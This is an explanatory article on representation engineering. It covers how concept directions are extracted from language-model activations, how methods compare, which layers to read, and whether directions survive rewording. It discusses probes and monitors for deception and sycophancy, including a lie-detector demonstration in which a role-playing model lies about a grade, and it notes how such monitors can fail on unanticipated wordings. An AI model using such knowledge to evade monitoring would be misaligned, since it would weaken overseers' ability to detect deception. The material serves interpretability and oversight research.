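# Representation engineering: extracting concept directions from language models and testing whether they survive rewording

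## Activations, directions and the idea of a concept inside a model

Representation engineering is a family of methods for studying and controlling large language models through the numbers they compute internally. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts such as truth, honesty or harm. The pattern is usually a direction, meaning a vector along which the model's internal state shifts when the concept is present. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *Representation Engineering*, but most of the ideas behind it are older.

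In all of this work, researchers find a direction by comparing example texts, so the direction may represent the wording of those texts rather than the concept they express. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what happens in a model between input and output.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("truthfulness" might become "truthful" and "ness"), and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). The last step turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

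Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given token, each head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then brings over a mix of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. This is how the information that "boys" is plural can reach the end of "The boys that the teacher sees", where the model has to predict "are" or "is". The MLP works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, say that it transforms features and retrieves facts.

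Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running list of numbers at every token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the arithmetic for one token is:

*stream after layer 5 = stream after layer 4 + attention output of layer 5 + MLP output of layer 5*

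The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding lookup and everything the layers have added so far. Information stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. The attention output is also a sum, with one term per head, so a researcher can isolate the contribution of one head or add up the contributions of several.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, this list has hundreds of entries in a small model and, according to Elhage and colleagues, tens of thousands in a large one. A twenty-token sentence in a 96-layer model produces 1,920 such lists, one per layer per token, and a concept might show up in only some of them.

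### Dot products and cosine similarity

A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In a toy model whose activations have three entries, the concept direction for honesty might be (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The reading for an activation is its dot product with this direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the activation (0, 3, 4), the reading is 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For (0, −3, −4), it is −5. For (0, 4, −3), it is 0 because that arrow is at right angles to the honesty direction, so moving an activation along it leaves the reading unchanged.

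The activation (12, 3, 4) also has a dot product of 5 with the honesty direction, because the direction has a zero where the activation has its 12. But this activation points mostly away from the honesty direction's line, which cosine similarity takes into account by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). The activation (0, 3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine with the honesty direction is 5/5 = 1. The activation (12, 3, 4) has length 13, so its cosine is 5/13, or about 0.38. The dot product measures how much of the direction an activation contains, while the cosine measures how much of the activation the direction accounts for. Researchers mostly use the dot product for readings and the cosine for comparing one concept direction with another.

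A cosine near zero between two concept directions is only weak evidence that the model represents those concepts separately, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For the same reason, a high cosine is less likely to arise by chance.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, and that the distance of an activation along a direction corresponds to the amount of that concept in the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If an activation reaches far along it, the model is, at that layer, representing the input as strongly involving fur. The hypothesis also predicts that adding the direction to the activation will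 push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and that subtracting it will push the behaviour away.

Representation engineering treats a concept as a direction rather than a single entry in the list of activations. Early work looked for single neurons that respond to single concepts and found some, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Individual entries in the residual stream also have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behavior. A space of 4,000 dimensions can have only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

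The hypothesis has a weak version, that some concepts have directions of this kind, and a strong version, that all of them do. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, treat the hypothesis as the foundation of the field and find much better support for the weak version. Counterexamples to the strong version include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

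In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticize debates over whether the hypothesis is true, because they think the question has no answer until someone specifies the model, the place inside it, the concept and the test inputs. In one of their examples, the choice of concept greatly changed the result. Researchers trained probes on a small GPT model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. (A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a label from activations.) They first tried probes for black versus white stones, which reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their color.

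Rewording tests the last item on that list of requirements. The model, the layer and the concept stay the same, and the inputs change.

### Where the idea came from

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" first appeared in cognitive science in 1976, where it referred to the idea that people picture numbers along a line. A 2022 paper on superposition made the phrase common in machine learning, though the observation it describes there is older. Lee and colleagues count five papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

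Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the vectors that an earlier type of language model had learned for individual words. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose closest word, by cosine similarity, is "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time.

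The result was real but more fragile than its fame suggests. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies but under 30% on a larger one that included other relations. Each word also had only one vector, whatever the sentence around it, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about money. A transformer's activations depend on context, so it makes sense to look in them for a concept as something separate from a word.

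Probing began at about the same time. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers first trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors in 2015, and by 2016 they were doing the same with the internal states of translation systems. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe as a general tool, fitting a separate probe to each layer. In the networks they examined, the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

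In computer vision, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) moved from labels to concepts chosen by the user in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They defined a concept by a set of examples, such as photographs of striped things. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for those pictures from its activations for random ones, and called the vector perpendicular to the boundary the "concept activation vector" for stripes. Then they measured how the network's "zebra" score changed when an activation moved slightly along that vector. They used the share of zebra pictures whose score rose as a measure of how much stripes mattered to the network's classification of zebras.

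Two of their observations still hold. The first is that the procedure always returns a vector, even for a randomly chosen set of images. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and kept a concept only if its effect was consistent across runs. The second is that a vector can capture more from its examples than the intended concept. When they built a vector from images of CEOs and used it to sort images of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, because the vector had captured the CEOs' clothing as well as their job.

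### Top-down and bottom-up

By 2023 several groups had applied these ideas to large language models, finding directions for truth or adding difference vectors to activations to change what a model wrote. Zou and colleagues grouped this work under the name "representation engineering" and divided it into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which alters the activations to change behaviour. Adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, or removing it, is now usually called steering.

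Zou and colleagues also contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which dominated research on model internals at the time and which they describe as working from the bottom up. Researchers using that approach typically identify a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour, such as the pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input. Zou and colleagues instead start with a concept, such as honesty, and ask what the activity of the whole network looks like when it is present. They take the contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought through connections between neurons and another through patterns of activity across large populations of them. The Center for AI Safety's *Representation Engineering*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to an MRI scan. The researcher asks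 a model to answer a question truthfully, then to answer it with a lie, and looks at the difference in activations.

Proponents of the top-down method argue against relying on circuits because finding one takes a great deal of manual work. They also note that networks often keep working after researchers delete entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they depend on exact wiring. The top-down method is faster, but a direction doesn't show how the model arrived at the concept or which later components respond to it. Barez and colleagues also point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures inside the model that matter for refusal. The two approaches have become less distinct since 2023, and Barez and colleagues' survey of mechanistic interpretability includes representation engineering.

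### Why rewording matters

Zou and colleagues call a model honest if it asserts what it believes, and truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods. Honesty in this sense is a relation between a statement and a belief, so it doesn't depend on any particular word. Researchers usually look for it by comparing prompts that ask for the truth with prompts that ask for a lie, but those prompts differ in vocabulary as well as in honesty. A direction fitted to them might respond to the word "honest" and related words rather than to honesty itself. If it does represent honesty, its reading should survive a synonym, a paraphrase, a translation into French or a change in the format of the question. This requirement is close to the definition of a concept that Barez and colleagues adopt: a reusable unit of information that remains identifiable across contexts.

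An ordinary direction can fail badly because it picks up style as well as the concept it is meant to capture. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They arranged the training examples so that 95% of the harmful requests were phrased as role-play or hypotheticals, while 95% of the harmless ones were plain. The simplest kind of direction, the average activation of one group minus the average of the other, correctly classified 94.7% of new examples with the same mixture, but only 44.0% when they reversed the link between style and harm. This is not a pure test of wording, because they changed the mixture of prompts and did not reword individual ones.

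A second task in the same study, on GPT-2, gave a starker result. The concept was grammatical number, and most plural subjects in the training data had a relative clause attached. Accuracy was 93.3% with the original mixture, 50.0% with a balanced one and 6.0% with a reversed one. A direction that responded only to the relative clause would have scored about 95%, 50% and 5%.

The activations still contained the concept. Karlekar and colleagues also fitted directions with a method that uses each example's style label to separate what the styles share from what is specific to each. The shared direction still scored 81.5% on harmful requests and 84.5% on grammatical number after the reversal. The failure therefore came largely from the direction the simple method had picked. Standard evaluations might have missed this failure because most use synthetic or hand-picked examples. *RepBench* (2026),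 a project to build better test material from existing benchmarks, gives the reliance on such examples as a reason why it is hard to rule out that a method has fitted surface patterns.

Monitoring is one use that depends on getting this right. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector that takes a reading at every token the model writes. In one demonstration, the model plays a student who got a D− and threw away the teacher's gradebook. It first admits to the D− when asked what it would tell the teacher, but claims a B+ when pressed about needing to avoid a bad grade, and the detector responds more strongly to the lie. In practice, such a monitor has to catch lies in wordings that nobody anticipated when fitting the direction, and it should not respond when a text merely discusses lying.

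Steering also depends on the direction, but it can work even when the direction detects the concept poorly. In the experiment on harmful requests, the direction whose accuracy had dropped to 44.0% still steered the model. After the intervention, the response that matched the original prompt was on average only 0.044 times as likely, per token, as its opposite. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across 11 tasks, where directions taken from two fine-tuning methods that are good at changing behaviour detected the concepts only slightly better than random directions.

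## Computing a concept direction from contrasting examples

The lie detector of Zou and colleagues and the harm directions that Karlekar and colleagues tested both started from two groups of texts and a rule for reducing the model's activations on them to one vector. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, divides this procedure into three steps. The researcher chooses texts related to the concept, collects the model's activations on them, and uses those activations to calculate a vector, or a more complicated object, that represents the concept. The texts can be examples of the concept, counterexamples, neutral texts, or unlabelled texts.

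Wording gets into the direction at the first step, through the choice of texts. How much of it stays there depends on the third.

### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain imaging. It starts from a prompt template. To find a direction for truthfulness, they write "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", insert a question and an answer, and end with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model then has to predict a word such as "high" or "low", so the activation at the last token of the prompt should contain whatever the model has computed about the answer's truthfulness.

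Accuracy can depend heavily on the template. On a dataset of more and less pleasant scenarios, it fell sharply when Zou and colleagues fed in the scenarios alone. The template names the concept the same way in every example, so the name cancels when they subtract one activation from another. The choice of name can still matter, because the word affects what the model computes at the last token. For the question-answering dataset CommonsenseQA, they used "correctness" in the template for their smaller models and "plausibility" for the larger ones, which suggests that the two words didn't work equally well across models.

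Next, they run the model on each filled-in template and keep the activation at the last token, one vector per layer (the next section covers the choice of layer and token). They pair these vectors, subtract one vector in each pair from the other, and scale every difference to length 1 so that no pair dominates. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. That line, the first principal component, is the concept direction. Sets of 5 to 128 examples are usually enough.

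To score a new text, they put it into the same template, take the activation at the same layer and token, normalise it as in training, and compute its dot product with the direction. In a multiple-choice test, they predict the answer with the highest score.

Ideally, each pair has one positive and one negative example, but Zou and colleagues found that random pairs of unlabelled texts also work. They prefer unlabelled texts for most of their experiments because human labels introduce errors. Those errors would be a serious problem if the model's representation of a concept were more accurate than the labellers' understanding of it. The drawback of unlabelled texts is that they differ in many ways, and the procedure doesn't specify which difference PCA should find.

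### One text under two instructions

Zou and colleagues use one method for properties of a text that the model reads, such as truthfulness, and another for "functions", which are things the model does, such as lying, power-seeking and following instructions. For functions, they keep the text fixed and change the instruction.

For honesty, the researchers present a true statement as the model's own reply to a user. In one version, the user has asked the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. They cut the reply off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and each time take the activation at the last remaining token under both instructions. A 20-token statement thus provides 20 pairs. They use every token because, in their view, the model has to be honest or dishonest each time it predicts the next one.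 The resulting direction distinguished the two instructions on more than 90% of held-out examples.

Both members of a pair contain the same statement, so the statement's subject, grammar and length cancel. The instructions differ, and attention heads can carry information about them forward to the reply tokens, where the readings are taken. A direction could therefore score above 90% on examples with the same two instructions by responding to the word "dishonest".

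Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same design on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put 306 true facts after a prompt describing the assistant as honest or deceptive, and removed the last five words of each fact so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. They left the prompt's tokens out of the fit because these contain the label and would have made detection trivial. This removes the most obvious shortcut, but the fact's tokens still carry information from the prompt through attention.

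The pairs for their two other concepts are designed very differently. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong, a professor asserts that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or says that it is in Kyrgyzstan. A direction fitted to such pairs might detect only agreement, so in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples the reply agrees with a professor who is right. For high-stakes situations, the pairs are matched much less closely. One pair contrasts a request for help with designing a park with a request to assess whether a dam will fail, which includes the phrase "Lives are at stake". The topic, vocabulary and urgency therefore all change along with the stakes.

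### Three ways to fit the direction

Given the activations, researchers mostly use one of three methods. The simplest is the difference of means:

*v = (average of the positive activations) − (average of the negative activations)*

Taking the difference between the two groups' averages requires a label for every example but no pairs. If the examples do come in pairs, the result is the same as the average of the pair differences. The method assumes that everything except the concept averages out between the two groups, which was not true of Karlekar and colleagues' harmful requests, most of which were phrased as role-play or hypotheticals. The method also extends to concepts with more than two values, such as days of the week or kinds of animal. For these, *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between the averages of every pair of classes and looks for the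 few directions that best summarise all the differences.

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that the difference of means is the best single vector to add to every negative activation if the goal is to minimize the average squared distance to the positive partners. This is because the difference of means equals the mean of the pair differences, and the mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them. The result doesn't imply that the difference of means is the best detector, or that it contains only the concept.

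Logistic regression also needs labels and no pairs. It models the probability that an activation x is positive as

*P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))*

and chooses the vector w and the number b that make the true labels as likely as possible. The concept direction is w, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the groups. The method assumes that such a boundary exists, and it uses whatever helps to separate the groups, however small a part of their average difference that is. If activations have more entries than there are examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even with random labels. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, as Bajwa and Poesio do, and test on new examples.

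Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that the vector w from logistic regression can miss the concept's direction even on clean data. They consider a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Variation in the unrelated feature across statements then adds noise to the truth readings. Logistic regression reduces this noise by tilting w away from the unrelated feature's direction, which also tilts it away from the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature is equally common in both groups.

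They also show that multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each group, tilts it in the same way as logistic regression. They prove that the corrected direction coincides with that of logistic regression when data is unlimited and both groups have the same spread. They apply the correction only to new examples from the dataset that supplied the direction. On other datasets, where the spread may differ, they use the plain difference of means.

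The third method is PCA on pair differences. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences, it looks for

*the vector v of length 1 for which the readings v·d₁, v·d₂, … have the largest variance*

PCA itself uses no labels. It assumes that the concept accounts for more of the variation among the differences than anything else does.

There is a trap in this method. Variance measures spread around an average, so PCA begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every difference is a positive minus a negative, that average is the difference of means, and PCA discards the very thing the researcher wants to find. Zou and colleagues avoid this in the recipe for functions by reversing the sign of every other difference, and in the recipe for concepts they shuffle the pairs. With about half of the signs reversed, the differences average to roughly zero, and the matrix that PCA analyses becomes

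*(covariance of the original differences) + m mᵀ*

where m is the average difference before the reversals and m mᵀ is the table of products of its entries. The first term describes how the pairs vary among themselves, and the second describes what they have in common. When m is long compared with the variation among pairs, the first principal component lies close to the difference of means. If the pairs also differ by widely varying amounts in, say, length, the component may follow length instead.

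*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, avoids the problem in another way. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves half the difference between them, with opposite signs, so the average is exactly zero.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries. The positive examples have activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the negative examples have activations (1, 1) and (0, 2).

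The positive examples average (2.5, 1.5) and the negative examples average (0.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (2, 0). The dot products with this direction are 6 and 4 for the positives and 2 and 0 for the negatives, so any threshold between 2 and 4 separates the two groups.

For PCA, we pair the first positive with the first negative and the second with the second. Both differences are (2, 0). Subtracting their average leaves (0, 0) twice, so there is no variance and no first principal component. Im and Li also describe this case. Reversing the second difference gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0). These average to zero and vary only along the horizontal axis, so the first principal component lies along that axis.

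But PCA doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so it can return either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The first gives readings of 3 and 2 for the positives and 1 and 0 for the negatives, an AUC of 1.0. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The second gives −3 and −2 for the positives and −1 and 0 for the negatives, an AUC of 0. Choosing the correct sign requires labels. *EasySteer* reverses the direction if the positives have a lower average reading than the negatives. Here (−1, 0) gives averages of −2.5 for the positives and −0.5 for the negatives, so it would become (1, 0).

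Logistic regression gives a different direction. When a flat boundary can separate the groups and there is no penalty, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin. In this example, that boundary is the line where the two entries add up to 3, so the direction is (1, 1). Both positives have a reading of 4, and both negatives have a reading of 2. This direction and the difference of means both classify all four examples correctly, but their cosine similarity is only 0.71.

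Marks and Tegmark describe this tilt. The two positives differ from each other by (−1, 1), and so do the two negatives, as if a second feature varied along that line in both groups. The logistic regression direction is at right angles to that line. If the second feature is a formal tone, a more formal version of (2, 2) would be (1, 3). Its reading along (1, 1) is still 4, but its reading along (2, 0) falls to 2, the same as for the negative example (1, 1). In this case the logistic regression direction survives the rewording and the difference of means does not. Logistic regression could correct for tone only because the training examples varied in tone.

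The advantage reverses for steering, where (2, 0) works better than (1, 1). Adding (2, 0) to either negative example gives exactly its positive partner. Adding (1, 1) to (0, 2) gives (1, 3), which changes the tone as well as the concept.

### The TruthfulQA result of 2023

The best-known early result for LAT comes from TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard way to score a model is to take the answer it assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues instead took the answer with the highest truthfulness reading. They computed the direction from three separate sets of examples. The first consisted of 50 school science questions from a benchmark called ARC-Challenge, and the second of five question-and-answer examples written by a Llama 2 model. The third consisted of the six sample questions that usually accompany TruthfulQA, with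 a false answer added to each. The table shows accuracy in percent for three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model.

| Scoring method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Asking the model | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
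| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

They concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness and often knowingly give answers that depart from it. The first claim has some support, since a direction computed from a handful of science questions also worked on questions about misconceptions. However, all three sets used the same format of a question, an answer and a request to judge truthfulness, so the experiment changed the topic and source of the examples much more than their form.

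The second half is weaker. Standard scoring measures which answer is the most probable text, and a popular misconception can be probable even if the model has no tendency to lie. A fairer comparison is with the "Asking the model" row, for which the researchers had the model rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". LAT beat this by 9.6 to 13.5 points on average. But on the 13B model, the gain was at most 3.9 points, and the direction from science questions did slightly worse than asking.

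Zou and colleagues describe the extraction as unsupervised, but they used labeled examples to choose the layer and the sign. These were 25 further science questions for the first set and five further model-written examples for the second. For the third set, they used the same six sample questions to extract the direction and to choose the layer and sign. The choice of layer could make a large difference to accuracy. With the third set on the 13B model, accuracy was 54.2% at the layer chosen using the labels and 64.2% at the best layer.

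### How the methods rank at detecting concepts

The same researchers compared several ways of fitting the direction, using the pleasantness of everyday scenarios as the concept. Logistic regression classified best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall across their tests, which included both classification and interventions. A direction computed from two words alone, the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", also classified well.

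Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AxBench*. They took descriptions of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write texts that include each one. For each concept, they fitted every method on 144 examples, half of them positive, and tested it on about 72 more. They did this at two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average AUC of the main methods.

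| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| SAE feature selected with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Counting words, with no access to activations | 0.914 |
| LAT | 0.712 |
| SAE feature selected by its existing description | 0.695 |
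| PCA on the positive examples alone | 0.652 |

(An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and an SAE feature is one entry in it. A later section covers them.)

The top three are statistically indistinguishable. With labels available, the choice between the difference of means and logistic regression did not measurably affect detection on these data, despite the tilt in the worked example.

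LAT's low score is weak evidence of how well LAT works with good pairs. Wu and colleagues paired activations at random from the whole set, so if the two groups contribute similar numbers, about half the pairs come from a single group and contain no contrast in the concept. The positive and negative texts also answered different instructions, whereas Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in the concept. Finding the concept direction is even harder with PCA on the positives alone. In the worked example, it would return the line joining (3, 1) and (2, 2), along which the tone varies.

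A classifier that used only word counts, and none of the model's activations, came within 0.03 of the best method. This is the most important result in the table for the question of rewording, because it shows that most concepts in the benchmark had a recognisable vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma model itself wrote the negative ones, so a direction can also pick up the author's style along with the concept. Wu and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and included harder negatives in the test, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. These catch a direction that responds to the word alone, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a direction still detects a concept expressed in unusual words.

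The methods rank differently at steering. On the same concepts, the logistic regression probe scored less than half as high as the difference of means, and neither came close to prompting the model. SAEs also steered poorly in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that they steer much better with more carefully labelled features. Im and Li found that the difference of means steered best on all seven behaviours they tried. On an AI's willingness to accept correction, for example, it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for a classifier and 68% for PCA. Their PCA formula takes the differences without reversing any signs, so the centring step may explain part of its failure. They noticed that PCA's direction was nearly perpendicular to the one separating the two groups, as expected if centring had removed the average difference.

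These results suggest a rule of thumb that logistic regression is better for reading and the difference of means is better for steering. Bajwa and Poesio tested this within a single set-up. It held for deception and high-stakes situations but reversed for sycophancy, a reversal they attribute partly to the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) covers 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative examples, and reports that steering was more reliable on datasets where the two groups lay further apart, both along the logistic regression direction and along the difference of means.

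### Generating the examples from a description

Many studies now use one language model to write the examples for another, as AxBench does. A typical case is persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sarcasm. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows a method from Chen and colleagues that starts with a trait and its opposite. For each, the researchers prepare five versions of an instruction to display it, and the target model answers 20 questions under these instructions. GPT-4.1-mini then grades every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for displaying the intended trait, and the researchers keep only answers that score at least 50 on both. The persona vector is the average activation over the remaining answers with the trait minus the average over those with its opposite.

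The procedure now requires little human writing. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the five pairs of instructions, and the target, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, produced 400 responses. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the approach on a larger scale in *The Assistant Axis*. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to develop 275 roles (such as editor, jester and ghost), five instructions for each role, and 240 questions shared by all the roles. This gave 1,200 responses per role, and a judge model removed those that didn't fit the role.

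Lu and colleagues used both the difference of means and PCA to look for an "Assistant Axis", a direction for how far a model is acting as its usual helpful self. The difference of means was the average activation in the default state minus the average over the roles. The PCA direction was the first principal component of the role vectors. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in all three models they studied, which is very high for a space of thousands of dimensions. They still recommend the difference of means to anyone repeating the work on another model, because the largest variation among roles there may not be between assistant and non-assistant.

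Using several versions of the instruction and many different questions makes a persona vector less likely to depend on one phrase. However, the persona recipe compares different replies, while Zou and colleagues' recipe for lying compares the same reply under two instructions. A sarcastic answer probably differs from a sincere one in length, punctuation and word choice, and these differences go into the average along with the trait. The grader doesn't remove them, since it checks only that the trait is present and that the answer makes sense.

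If one language model writes all the instructions, its habits could also affect the result. *PERSONA* (2026) tested this by having several models write the instructions and applying the resulting vectors to the same target, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The vectors worked when the instructions came from different model families, including small open models. However, *PERSONA* evaluated the vectors by testing the steered model on a personality benchmark, and two vectors can produce similar personalities without pointing in the same direction or detecting the trait equally well in new text.

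*AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats constructing the contrast as a central problem of steering. It lists what often differs between positive and negative prompts besides the concept: length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing. Any of these differences can end up in the direction.

One remedy is to make the two sentences in each pair as similar as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 100 subjects per concept and put each into a fixed sentence twice, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Both sentences have the same subject and syntax, so neither can contribute to the average difference. But every positive sentence ends in "happy" and every negative one in "sad", so the direction contains the difference between those two words as well as any difference in emotion. Sentences with "cheerful"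 and "gloomy" could separate the emotion from the specific words, which always change together in the training pairs.

Longer texts spread a concept over more words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers computed steering directions for 58 concepts, using 64 pairs of contrasting passages per concept written by Claude Opus 4.8. They left out the first token of every passage because models give it a large share of their attention whatever it is. They also dropped one concept, xylophones, because its direction didn't make the target model talk about xylophones. This kind of check catches directions that have no effect, but it would miss a direction that brings up the right subject and also carries the style of the generated passages.

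## Which layer and which token to read

The methods in the previous section need only a few activations per text, but a model computes one for every token at every layer. Researchers often use the last token's activation at a layer near the middle of the model. The usual argument for a middle layer is that early layers stay close to the words of the input and late layers prepare the next token, so meaning should be easiest to find in between. If so, rewording a sentence should change its activations least in the middle layers.

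Zou and colleagues tested whether a model can tell more pleasant scenarios from less pleasant ones, a task they call utility estimation. They compared accuracy at the word "happiness" in the template with accuracy at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was high in the middle layers at both tokens, but in later layers it was high only at the last token. This may be because the late-layer activation at "happiness" mostly serves to predict the next word, which has little to do with the scenario. At the last token, the model is predicting its answer, which requires the concept.

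### Testing the usual argument

Negated words can be used to test the claim about early layers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed sentiment directions for the 12-layer GPT-2 small and measured sentiment at negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail". In the first couple of layers, "fail" read as negative, as it would on its own. By the tenth layer, the reading had flipped in 78 to 100% of their 27 examples, depending on how they fitted the direction.

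*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers evidence for reading late layers. It used the "logit lens", which takes the model's final step, converting an activation into next-token scores, and applies it to earlier layers. On prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the logit lens never gave the right word in layers 0 to 15 of Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. Right answers appeared abruptly between layers 18 and 24. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", a small nonlinear network trained on the activations found the right word 91% of the time at layer 5, though the network could have learned part of the sequence in training rather than reading it from the activations.

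The best layer for steering depends on the concept. When Billa tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris" in Gemma-2-2B, steering had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22. Steering at the middle layer did work for refusal in a small Llama model.

For reading, a middle layer is a safer default. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer 44% of the way through each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) before running their experiments. They then tried ten depths for three concepts (truthfulness, sentiment, and whether the model could answer a question correctly). In every model, the AUC at the chosen layer, averaged over the concepts, was within 0.004 of the best. This doesn't show that the middle is special, because other layers may have done almost as well.

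### How similar reworded sentences are at each layer

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, measured how similar activations are across translations. For each English sentence, they found the English sentence with the closest activation and checked whether the translations of the two also had close activations. If activations reflect meaning, sentences that are neighbours in English should also be neighbours in Italian. The score is near 0 if the neighbours match across languages and 1 if the two sets of activations are unrelated.

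The researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs from novels for each of six languages. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the central layers matched best for every language, and the last layer still matched better than the first. Three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. When they shuffled the pairs, the score was 1 at every layer.

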